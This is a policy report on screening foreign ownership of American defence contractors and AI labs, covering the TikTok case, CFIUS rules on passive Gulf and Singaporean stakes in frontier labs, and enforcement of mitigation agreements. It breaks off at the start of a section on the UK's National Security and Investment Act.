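A lab can sell to the armed forces without handling classified information, and checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) have traditionally not applied to those sales. In section 847 of the 2020 defence authorisation act, Congress told the Defense Department to extend the checks to them. The department issued an internal instruction in 2024 and published a proposed rule on May 7, 2026.

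The two together would require many contractors and subcontractors on unclassified work to disclose their owners and any foreign influence to DCSA for the first time, according to Covington (2026). If DCSA found a risk, the company would have to accept mitigation measures. According to Armstrong Teasdale's *DOD's FOCI Expansion Proposal* (2026), the proposed duty applies to contracts worth more than $5 million. Companies would have to keep their disclosures up to date. Clifford Chance (2026) expects many contractors to face significant new disclosure obligations.

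Contracts for commercial products and services would generally be exempt. This could matter a lot to AI labs, which often sell the armed forces something close to what any business can buy. But a senior defence official could apply the rule to a commercial contract that posed a security risk. The department had not yet named that official when Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026) appeared.

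The extension was still a proposal when the comment period closed on July 6, 2026. The department had received 36 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026). Contractors do not have to comply until the department issues a final rule.

### Why officials rejected TikTok's draft

The TikTok case began with ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, another video app, after which ByteDance relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018. CFIUS started asking questions in 2019 and concluded in August 2020 that TikTok could not sufficiently reduce the national-security risk. President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest, but the government negotiated with the company from January 2021 to August 2022.

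TikTok began carrying out the plan before any agreement was signed. It set up the data security subsidiary in July 2022, according to Lawfare, and says it has spent more than $2 billion on the plan. TikTok said a signed agreement would add the parts that depended on the government, mainly a board of directors approved by CFIUS and official vetting of senior managers. The company says officials stopped substantive negotiations after the August draft.

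Officials objected that some American data would still have gone to China under the draft's exceptions, and that ByteDance's executives would have kept a role in directing the American business. They also objected to the many decisions at the subsidiary that ByteDance would have reserved for itself, including new lines of business, mergers, a stock-market listing and any deal with a named competitor. Another objection was that a second American company, TikTok Inc., would have continued to set business strategy and develop product features with ByteDance employees on its board.

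The government also doubted that it could detect cheating. It told the court that Oracle would need roughly three years to review TikTok's code, which ran to about two billion lines and which ByteDance's engineers kept changing. One of TikTok's own witnesses described the American and global apps as "highly integrated", which suggested that separating them cleanly would be difficult.

Supporters of the draft agreement had serious arguments. Christopher Simkins, a former Justice Department lawyer who had worked on CFIUS cases and gave evidence for TikTok, called the draft the most thorough mitigation agreement he had seen in 20 years. Aaronson and colleagues argued that the government had no evidence that the safeguards would fail, and that officials would have seen more of TikTok's operations than of any other social network's.

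Simkins thought the agreement would work "if implemented as written", and officials did not trust ByteDance to implement it that way, so both sides could be right about the text. Even a detailed agreement is of limited use if the government distrusts the owner and cannot check the product itself.

### The divestiture law and the Supreme Court

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on April 24, 2024, made it illegal to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States from January 19, 2025 unless ByteDance divested. A sale qualified only if the President found that it ended Chinese control and left no operational relationship with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. An app could count as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country held at least 20% of the company behind it.

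TikTok argued that the law violated free speech, and that the draft agreement would have protected national security with less harm to its users. In December 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington assumed that the strictest constitutional test applied and still upheld the law. The court accepted the government's concerns about data collection and content manipulation, and the government's judgement that the draft agreement was not enough.

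The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok divestiture law on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. It used a less demanding test and relied on the danger to Americans' data, without deciding whether fear of Chinese propaganda alone could have justified the law. It also gave the government latitude to choose divestiture over the security agreement TikTok had proposed. A foreign-owned AI company with millions of American users would therefore find it hard to argue that the government must try a mitigation agreement first, although the ruling concerned a law passed by Congress, not a CFIUS decision.

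### The 2026 joint venture

President Trump put off enforcement several times and approved the outline of a deal by executive order on September 25, 2025. The parties closed it on January 22, 2026, just before the last deadline, as SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reported. The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, has these owners, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*:

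- New investors hold 50%, including 15% each for Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX.
- Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1%.
- ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the statute's 20% threshold, and is the largest single shareholder.

The joint venture's board has seven members, most of them American, and includes TikTok's chief executive, Shouzi Chew (Lv, 2026, *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*). The directors also include an Oracle executive and an MGX executive, David Scott, who sits on the security committee, according to an announcement on Silver Lake's website. The joint venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, and its security chief, Will Farrell, both gave sworn statements as TikTok managers in the 2024 lawsuit.

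The 2022 draft would have barred Chew and all other ByteDance employees from the data security subsidiary's board and let officials reject any director. The joint venture relies much more on who owns the company. ByteDance has lost its majority, but one of its senior executives sits on the board. Investors with commercial interests in the app have taken the place of directors whose first duty would have been to national security.

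The venture is responsible for American users' data, content moderation and the security of the software and the algorithm. ByteDance keeps the intellectual property in the algorithm, according to Yicai Global. Other TikTok companies that ByteDance controls still run the advertising and e-commerce businesses in the United States. ByteDance needed China's consent to let the venture use the algorithm.

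The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that had supported the government in court, argues that the deal leaves much of the original danger in place because Beijing could still influence what Americans see and concerns remain about how the app stores its data (FDD, 2026). The critics' best evidence is the algorithm, since ByteDance's engineers could still shape the app from China if the venture depends on ByteDance to improve it. Such dependence would also be hard to reconcile with the statute's ban on cooperation over the algorithm, though the law let the President decide whether the deal qualified, and he found that it did.

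The company replies that American investors own most of the venture and that the venture makes its own decisions on content moderation. It says the venture will retrain the algorithm on American users' data. The data, apps and algorithm are hosted in Oracle's American cloud, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC established in compliance with the Executive Order*.

Retraining would reduce ByteDance's influence over what the algorithm recommends, but the venture would still use a system that ByteDance designed. The companies did not publish their contracts when they announced the deal, so outsiders could not check how much the venture could change that system without ByteDance's help.

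## How are Gulf and other state investors kept passive in AI labs?

MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm with a director on the TikTok venture's security committee, also owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It has no publicly reported board seat at any of the three. A state investor has a good reason to accept a passive role, because a stake without certain rights falls outside CFIUS's authority. Much of what keeps these investors passive is therefore probably in private contracts, which the public rarely sees.

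### The rights that make a small stake reviewable

A non-controlling stake in a sensitive American business becomes reviewable if it gives the investor a board or observer seat, a say in sensitive decisions, or access to material non-public technical information. Such information is know-how needed to develop or produce a critical technology, or to understand how critical infrastructure works. In an example from FindLaw, an investor with 4% of a company has this access because it can read the source code of a pipeline's control system. Figures on a company's financial performance do not count, so a sovereign wealth fund can study a lab's revenue and losses and remain passive.

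The definition may leave a gap for AI. It covers critical technology and critical infrastructure, but not know-how at a business that is sensitive only because it holds personal data. If a lab's models were not on any export-control list and its data centres did not qualify as critical infrastructure, an investor could perhaps learn its training methods without triggering a review, although taking an observer seat would trigger one.

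Passive investors can keep some protections. Under the eCFR's rule on control, an investor may have the right to buy more shares in later funding rounds so that its ownership percentage does not fall. This right is valuable in a lab that raises money every few months.

### Funds, allied countries and compulsory filing

Some state investors buy into AI companies through investment funds, which a general partner manages and limited partners mostly finance. The eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* lets a passive foreign limited partner sit on the fund's advisory board without making its stake reviewable if the general partner is not foreign and alone manages the fund. The limited partner also must not be able to choose or dismiss the general partner on its own.

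The exception works for a Gulf fund that invests through a manager in California. It would not cover limited partners in a fund that MGX manages from Abu Dhabi, because the general partner would be foreign. MGX therefore has to remain a passive investor in the lab itself.

Fagan, Finstuen and colleagues (2023) explain in *CFIUS Issues Guidance On Disclosure of Information About Limited Partner Investors* that CFIUS may ask for the identity of every limited partner and for any side agreements, even if the fund has promised confidentiality. Before this guidance, CFIUS had often accepted summary information from well-known funds in allied countries. CFIUS keeps the names secret, so the public still does not learn who the investors are.

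Qualifying investors from four "excepted foreign states" get easier treatment, because CFIUS can review their investments only if they gain control. The Treasury Department's *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations* names Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, which Treasury chose partly because they share intelligence with the United States. No Gulf state is on the list, nor is Singapore.

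The compulsory filing rule for investors with substantial government ownership is unlikely to apply to a state fund's investment in a leading lab because its thresholds are high. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, a foreign government must hold at least 49% of the votes in the investor, and the investor must acquire at least 25% of the votes in the American business. If a general partner runs the investor, only the government's share of the general partner counts, so a fund could raise most of its money from a government without meeting the test. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a quarter of the company would have cost about $240 billion.

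The compulsory filing rule for critical technology applies to stakes of any size. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, the parties must file at least 30 days before the deal closes if the company develops a critical technology that would need US authorisation for export to the investor, and the investor gains control or one of the three rights. HSF Kramer report that 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 were compulsory, and that CFIUS formally found two breaches of the duty to file.

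### A 3% stake with and without an observer seat

Suppose a fund wholly owned by the UAE government buys 3% of an American lab for $15 billion. The lab counts as a sensitive business because it develops a critical technology.

| Terms of the stake | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and financial reports only | No | No |
| Shares and an observer seat; the technology needs no licence for export to the UAE | Yes | No |
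| Shares and an observer seat; the technology needs a licence | Yes | Yes, 30 days before closing |
| Shares now, an observer seat later; the technology needs a licence | Yes | Probably, 30 days before the first shares change hands |
| A limited partner's interest in a US-managed fund that meets the exception | No | No |

The fund pays the same $15 billion in each case. An observer would hear the directors discuss unreleased models and plans for the next training run.

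The regulation still includes a similar example, in which an investor with a 4% stake and an observer seat does not have to file. That example is a poor guide because it relies on a list of industries, while the main rule now depends on export licences.

Staged deals are the least certain case. Investors used to buy passive shares at once and wait for CFIUS's approval before taking up further rights. In 2023 the Treasury said that the filing deadline runs from the date the investor first acquires any of the shares. Fagan and colleagues point out that this seems to contradict the Treasury's 2020 explanation of the rule and could delay money that young companies need quickly.

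### The Known Investor pilot

The Known Investor pilot lets frequent investors give CFIUS information about themselves before they have a deal to file. In February 2026, the Treasury Department proposed conditions for the permanent programme. An investor would need to have filed at least three deals in the past three years and expect to file another within 12 months. An adversary government such as China's could not own more than 10% of the investor or have the right to appoint a director, and none of the investor's directors or officers could be a national of an adversary country.

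Gulf investors could have trouble meeting the condition that applicants not knowingly use equipment from companies on certain US blacklists, one of which includes the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. A fund with Huawei equipment in its office network might be ineligible. But applicants would choose which affiliates to enter, so a state could enter one fund and leave out a sister company with closer Chinese ties.

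The Known Investor Program's criteria are not formally limited to particular countries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Emirati investors filed 61 full notices between 2023 and 2025, more than investors from any country except China and Japan, so Abu Dhabi's funds are likely candidates. Outsiders cannot check whether those funds are in the pilot, because the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Known Investor Frequently Asked Questions* states that participants' names are confidential.

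A US official expects the fast-track programme for foreign investment to start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). It would not guarantee approval or change which deals CFIUS can review. It would not help with a fully passive stake, which needs no review. A state fund would gain most if it wanted a board seat or technical access.

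### Who owns what

MGX has the broadest holdings of any Gulf investor in frontier labs. The sovereign fund Mubadala and the technology company G42 launched it in 2024, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Its first fund closed at $49 billion in July 2026 and had invested in 14 companies, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026). Semafor reported that some of that money came from other sovereign wealth funds in the region.

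| Investor | Lab | Publicly known investment |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Joined a 2025 round that valued the lab at $300 billion |
| MGX | Anthropic | Joined the $30 billion Series G in February 2026 and the $65 billion Series H in May 2026 |
| MGX | xAI | Joined the last round before the merger with SpaceX |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | Joined the Series C in December 2024 |
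| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Joined the $13 billion Series F in September 2025 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Put $3 billion into the $20 billion Series E; now holds SpaceX shares |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joined the Series F; led the Series G with the investment firm Coatue |

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain described itself as a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, and that its shares converted into SpaceX shares after the merger. This left Humain with a very small stake in SpaceX. At the $1.77 trillion valuation expected for SpaceX's listing in June 2026, $3 billion would buy less than 0.2% of the company. The Omani state fund and Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding also joined xAI's Series C.

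MGX's stakes are harder to measure, because Hancock and Tolomia give the size of each round but not how much MGX contributed. The whole Series H came to about 7% of Anthropic's valuation, and MGX was one of many investors. Neither article mentions a board seat, a veto or technical access for any of these investors. The omission is weak evidence that they have none, since reports of funding rounds seldom describe side agreements.

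A stock-market listing does not necessarily reveal state investors. A US prospectus, such as the one in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has to name shareholders known to own more than 5% of a class of voting shares. At the Series H price, 5% of Anthropic would have cost about $48 billion, almost all of MGX's first fund. The same stake in SpaceX would have cost about $88 billion. A state could invest billions of dollars in either company without reaching the threshold, and non-voting shares do not count towards it.

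### G42 and Cerebras

The parties to a deal can rewrite it to make an investor passive, as happened with Cerebras, a Californian maker of very large AI chips. G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, was a shareholder in Cerebras and its main customer. When Cerebras filed for a stock-market listing in September 2024, it disclosed that G42 had provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year and agreed to buy another $335 million of shares.

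Cerebras and G42 had already notified CFIUS of the share purchase. They then changed the terms so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and asked to withdraw the notice because they said CFIUS had no authority over such a sale. But the case stayed open and delayed Cerebras's listing. In March 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the deal. It withdrew that listing plan in October.

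CFIUS's reasoning is confidential, so it is unclear whether officials accepted non-voting shares alone or also obtained further promises. The change did not affect the commercial relationship. A customer that provides 87% of a company's revenue can put pressure on it by delaying an order, even if the customer holds only non-voting shares.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. CFIUS had no role, because the investor was American and the company was foreign. The American government worried about what G42 would do with American technology, because G42 had done business with China. G42 had by then said it was selling its Chinese investments, and American officials also wanted it to remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

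Microsoft took an active role in G42. Its president, Brad Smith, joined the board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement on security and responsible use, which they worked out in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

Enforcement depended heavily on Microsoft. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft, which had just invested $1.5 billion in G42, could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. The US government had more direct leverage through export controls, because Microsoft needed licences to send advanced chips to the UAE.

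The companies did not publish the agreement when they announced the deal. In July 2024 two Republican House committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before the partnership went further.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic at first "ruled out taking the region's money on national security and moral grounds", according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In March 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had refused Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. But a subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares. The purchase made the fund a shareholder, although the money went to FTX's estate rather than to Anthropic.

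The policy changed in the summer of 2025. In a staff memo that WIRED published that July, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the Middle East had easily $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He admitted that the investments would probably enrich authoritarian rulers, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

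Amodei still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because they would put powerful AI within reach of authoritarian governments. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no such power, but he recognised that investors who might join future rounds would have some "soft power" over the company, which could make their later requests harder to refuse. He proposed to find out how much money Anthropic could raise without concessions, and to refuse any that investors requested.

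Qatar's fund joined the Anthropic round that closed that September, and MGX, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, joined the next two in 2026. Anthropic raised money from MGX within two years of turning away a Saudi buyer.

### Is passivity enough?

Amodei's own concern about future rounds gives critics of these investments a good argument. Labs need so much money that the next investment can matter more than the votes attached to the last one. A chief executive will listen to a fund that can invest several billion dollars, whether or not it has an observer seat. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

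Data centres may create a stronger dependence, since a lab cannot easily move one. G42 is building a roughly $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. According to Hancock, the campus will supply up to five gigawatts of power for AI data centres, including one gigawatt for a cluster called Stargate UAE. MGX was also among the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. The Emirati government could put pressure on OpenAI through electricity, permits or physical access to the Abu Dhabi site. CFIUS's rules on shareholdings would not cover any of this, but export controls would, because the chips are American.

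But the United States has been relaxing those controls for the UAE. In July 2026 the Commerce Department said it would "favorably review" applications to send chips and servers to the country for MGX, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The article also reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance with a cryptocurrency issued by a company with ties to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. These facts do not establish that the payment led to the rule.

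Singapore's experience suggests that a state's investments in AI labs do not guarantee easy access to chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department imposed new licence requirements on advanced AI chips for Singapore and four other countries because it saw a high risk of diversion. Nine months earlier, GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had led one of Anthropic's largest funding rounds.

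The main reply to the critics is that many investors compete to fund the leading labs, so none has much leverage. This is convincing for Anthropic at present. The company had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion more from its November listing and a private share sale. With that much money, it could do without MGX's next investment, and its founders and Long-Term Benefit Trust have enough votes to ignore an outside shareholder.

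However, having many investors does not help if a lab depends on a few suppliers, and some of Anthropic's suppliers have more ways to influence it than the Gulf funds appear to have. Zinner reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance the payments and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the same time and had agreed to provide up to $10 billion more on certain conditions. The reply is also less convincing for OpenAI, whose Emirati partners both invest in it and build its data centres.

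The investments, the data-centre contracts and Sheikh Tahnoon's positions are on the record, but it is so far only an inference that a Gulf state has used them to change a lab's decision about its models. The best-documented effect of Gulf money on a frontier lab is Anthropic's change of policy in 2025, which came before MGX had invested in any of the company's funding rounds. The prospect of investment was enough to bring about the change, and no rule about board seats or technical information could have prevented it.

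## Do companies keep their security agreements?

An investor that wants more than a passive stake in a lab may have to accept a mitigation agreement, which helps only if the companies keep to it. The public cannot tell how often they do, and the government may not know exactly either. The best evidence comes from the penalties the Treasury has published and from *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

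Treasury officials told GAO that most violations had been minor or technical. But they also said violations were hard to count, because agencies keep records differently and one reported breach may turn out to be several, or none. GAO's public report omits the number of letters agencies sent to companies about possible violations, a figure the Treasury considered sensitive.

### How officials check

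CFIUS had about five agreements in force at the end of 2000 and almost 230 at the end of 2022. The total has changed little since then, with 242 at the end of 2024 and 234 a year later. Agreements generally have no end date, so they accumulate unless officials terminate them.

The Treasury assigns one or more agencies to monitor each agreement, and a department that knows the technology usually leads. Since 2019 the Treasury has also been a joint lead on every new agreement. The Defense Department monitors the most agreements and aims to give each case officer about 15.

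People paid by the company do much of the routine checking. GAO reviewed a nonrepresentative sample of 19 agreements. Seventeen required the company to appoint staff, such as a security officer, who met set criteria, and eight required an outside auditor or monitor. An auditor checks compliance over a fixed period, while a monitor works with the company continuously. Officials can reject candidates for these jobs, and they rely on companies to report their own breaches.

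Sixteen of the 19 agreements let officials inspect the company. Before a site visit, officials coordinate with the company and draw up an agenda. They then examine buildings, records and systems, and interview staff. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists. At an AI lab they would need people who understand how engineers store model weights and move them between machines.

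Agencies made 79 site visits in 2024, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024* (2025) treats that number as a sign that CFIUS is "intensely focused" on compliance after a deal closes, though it is only about one visit for every three agreements. Officials prioritize riskier cases, so some companies may go years without a visit. When a visit is arranged in advance, officials are also more likely to find a missing policy than a hidden copy of a file.

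### Staffing and consistency

The five agencies GAO studied all added monitoring staff after 2016. The Treasury planned to roughly double its own team by the end of fiscal year 2024, but it had based the target on an estimate and not written down what the new staff were meant to achieve. Officials at other agencies said staffing levels affected their monitoring, and CFIUS had not coordinated staffing among its members. The agencies have since lost many experienced people, so the growth GAO recorded may not have lasted.

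The law requires a compliance plan for each agreement where appropriate, but the agencies interpreted this requirement differently. The Energy Department wrote a detailed plan for every agreement. Homeland Security wrote no specific plans, because its officials thought the agreements and their general guidance were enough. Justice Department officials understood that the Treasury kept the plans for everyone.

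GAO also found that CFIUS had no written committee-wide process for deciding on enforcement. All members must agree before CFIUS can fine a company, but no document set deadlines or explained how to settle a disagreement. Officials said this had delayed action against violators. Ending agreements that no longer served a purpose was a similar problem. It typically took many months and used up staff time. The Treasury accepted all five of GAO's recommendations.

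### The published penalties

Treasury Department's *CFIUS Enforcement* page lists nine penalties between 2018 and 2024.

| Year | Penalty | Breach | Harm or risk, according to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | A company repeatedly broke its agreement, including by failing to set up security policies and report adequately | Not described |
| 2019 | $750,000 | A company failed to restrict and monitor access to protected data under an interim order | Not described |
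| 2023 | $100,000 | The foreign buyer's interest remained unsold after the agreed deadline | The risk from foreign ownership lasted longer |
| 2023 | $200,000 | The same breach in a separate case | The same |
| 2023 | $990,000 | A company twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website | Customers may have put data and technology at risk without knowing it |
| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly | Harm to national security |
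| 2024 | $8.5 million | Majority shareholders arranged the removal of all independent directors, leaving no security director or working security committee | Nobody could carry out the required oversight |
| 2024 | $1.25 million | A filing contained five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures | CFIUS could not assess the deal properly |
| 2024 | $18 million | Companies failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when a deal closed | The foreign buyer could have gained access to the assets |

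Seven of the nine penalties were for breaking an agreement. The exceptions are the 2019 case, which concerned a temporary order, and the forged filing.

T-Mobile, the American mobile network, signed its agreement in 2018 over its merger with Sprint and the foreign ownership of the combined company. CFIUS found that T-Mobile broke a material provision between August 2020 and June 2021 by failing to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and by reporting some incidents late. The late reports delayed CFIUS's efforts to investigate and limit the damage. CFIUS sent its first penalty notice in 2023 and settled the case in 2024, about three years after the violations ended. T-Mobile has worked with CFIUS to improve its compliance.

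This is the only one of the nine cases in which the Treasury reports actual harm to national security rather than added risk. The Treasury does not say who gained access to the data, so the case is not evidence that T-Mobile's foreign owners misused their position. T-Mobile was the first company CFIUS named when announcing a penalty, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Publishes Enforcement Details, Including $60M Fine of T-Mobile* (2024). CFIUS could name it because T-Mobile had already disclosed the agreement.

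The four penalties for 2024 add up to $87.75 million, so the reported total of nearly $88 million is correct. T-Mobile's penalty makes up more than two thirds of it. Export Compliance Daily reported nearly $70 million in August of that year, which matches the total without the $18 million case. The government may collect less than the full amount, because CFIUS can waive parts of the $18 million if the companies complete the sale of the foreign buyer's interest and other remedies.

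Morrison Foerster's *Key Points from the 2023 CFIUS Annual Report* counts four penalties in 2023, while the Treasury lists three. The fourth is probably T-Mobile's, since CFIUS issued the notice in 2023 and settled the case in 2024.

The list of penalties leaves out breaches that officials decided not to fine. They may instead send a "Determination of Noncompliance Transmittal" letter, usually for a first, accidental and limited violation with little potential for harm. The Treasury's examples include failing to keep protected information on a separate network and failing to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. At an AI lab, either failure could mean that someone had copied the model weights.

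### The 2024 penalty rule

Until late 2024, the maximum fine for breaking an agreement was generally $250,000 per violation or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. The maximum for a false statement was also $250,000, so the company with the forged documents paid $1.25 million for five misstatements. A Treasury rule issued in November 2024 raised both $250,000 figures to $5 million, so five similar misstatements could now cost $25 million.

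The higher figure matters less when the breached agreement covers a large investment in a lab. For a $15 billion stake, the old rule already allowed a fine of up to $15 billion.

The three-business-day deadline for answering CFIUS's proposed terms comes from the same rule. Gibson Dunn's *Proposed Regulations and Recent GAO Report Signal Increased CFIUS Enforcement* explains that the draft also widened the information CFIUS could request about deals nobody had filed. The rule also gave companies an extended procedure for asking CFIUS to reconsider a penalty, according to StoneTurn's *Annual Report Shows CFIUS Extending Its Reach in 2024*.

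Three days is very little time for a lab to work out whether it can separate its networks or keep an investor's engineers away from its models. Morgan Lewis advises companies to decide early which conditions they could accept and which would end the deal.

### Suirui and Jupiter Systems

Jupiter Systems, a Californian company with about 30 employees, makes processors for the large video walls in military command centres. The Chinese video-conferencing company Suirui bought it in February 2020 for $7.5 million without notifying CFIUS. The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Suirui considered the deal too small to justify the possible cost of compliance. Every branch of the American military had bought Jupiter's products, but CFIUS did not contact the company until March 2024.

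In December 2024 CFIUS told Jupiter that its purchase by Suirui created security risks. One concern was that China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, held 8.9% of Suirui. CFIUS proposed an agreement that would have made Suirui a passive owner, restricted its access to Jupiter's products and data, and required independent cybersecurity audits. Suirui and Jupiter rejected the terms. CFIUS then rejected their filing because they had answered its questions late, and the two companies refused to file again, according to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2026).

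President Trump's order of July 8, 2025 gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter. Officials extended the deadline twice, to February 3, 2026, and Suirui missed it. On February 9 the Justice Department filed what it called the first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order of this kind.

Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms but needed approval from the Chinese government, which it briefed after each meeting with American officials. According to court filings, Suirui refused an offer of less than $10.5 million from NanoLumens, an American company. NanoLumens' chief executive told The Wire China that the talks had only been exploratory.

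On May 26, 2026, a federal judge gave control of Jupiter to a receiver, a manager who answers to the court. Suirui still owned the company but could no longer run it. The judge found that Suirui's control was itself a risk, so the government did not have to prove misconduct. Monitoring and reporting would not have been enough because they would have left Suirui in charge, according to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026).

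According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), the judge agreed with the companies on one legal point, that the owner in an enforcement case may argue that the government denied it due process. But he found that CFIUS had given Suirui enough notice and opportunity to respond. The companies appealed, and the judge refused to suspend the receivership in the meantime.

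By August 2026 Jupiter had less than $1 million in the bank and was close to bankruptcy, according to The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems, Part II*. The only financial help it could find was an offer from Suirui, which was still fighting the government. If Jupiter fails, the government will have removed a Chinese owner but lost a supplier that the military has used for more than 20 years.

Suirui never signed a mitigation agreement, so it could not have broken one, but the case shows how hard it can be to establish later what an owner saw. Jupiter's former chief executive said he had refused a request from Suirui's founder for Jupiter's software code and customer data. A former head of sales said Suirui got access to the "entire system" under the next chief executive. Jupiter's director of operations swore that Suirui had not sought access to the technical data. When asked in court whether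 there had been a breach through Jupiter's products, a CFIUS official said she could not answer without revealing classified information.

### Good compliance or weak detection?

CFIUS issued six penalties for broken agreements in 2023 and 2024, when it was monitoring around 240 agreements. That is about one penalty for every 40 agreements, which could mean that most companies comply or that officials miss most serious breaches.

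Enforcement seems to have been weak before 2023. CFIUS had issued only two penalties by then, but it issued seven in the next two years, after adding staff. The number of agreements hardly changed in those two years, so companies probably didn't suddenly start breaking them more often. T-Mobile's breaches dated from 2020 and 2021, and the two companies that missed their sale deadlines did so during the COVID pandemic. However, officials may have known about some older breaches and chosen not to fine anyone.

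The Treasury rarely discloses how officials learned of each violation. It would be a good sign if companies had promptly reported nearly all of them and inspectors rarely found more. In the website case, the Treasury does say that the company failed to disclose its own violations, but anyone who visited the site could have seen that the notice was missing.

Officials' present visits concentrate on risky cases, so they cannot use the results to estimate the breach rate across all agreements. Unannounced inspections of randomly chosen companies would provide better evidence because they would allow such an estimate. CFIUS could also have specialists try to reach protected data without authorisation, then check whether the company noticed and reported the attempt.

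### Would a fine protect model weights?

A fine of the size CFIUS has imposed so far would matter little to a leading lab. T-Mobile's $60 million fine is less than 0.05% of what Anthropic had on hand in October 2026. It would also be a low price for a foreign state to pay for a copy of a frontier model. CFIUS could impose far larger fines on a large deal, but investors have little reason to expect such fines until it does.

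Penalties other than fines may matter more to an investor. CFIUS can require a violator to file its future deals for up to five years, or reopen a cleared deal if no other remedy is adequate. A Gulf fund that hopes to join many funding rounds could lose more from delays and a damaged reputation than from a fine. This gives it a reason to comply, provided it thinks officials would detect a violation.

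Companies can fix many breaches by, for example, restoring a notice to a website, appointing a new security director or completing an overdue sale, but they cannot take back copied model weights or training methods that an investor's engineers have learned. In the $18 million case, the foreign buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary that held the sensitive assets, but this would do little good if the buyer had already copied them.

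Treasury officials told GAO that violations typically occur soon after an agreement begins, while companies are still writing policies and changing how they work. CFIUS would therefore do better to have someone test a lab's access controls before the deal closes than to rely on an audit a year later.

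## How does the United Kingdom screen AI acquisitions?

The UK relies less on fines than CFIUS does. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, some purchases are legally void if the buyer completes them without government approval. The buyer may also face civil or criminal penalties, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions*.

The Act took effect on January 4, 2022. The Cabinet Office's Investment Security Unit examines deals, and a minister decides whether to block them or impose conditions. The Act deliberately leaves "national security" undefined, as Dechert points out, and this gives the minister a lot of discretion.

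### Which deals need approval

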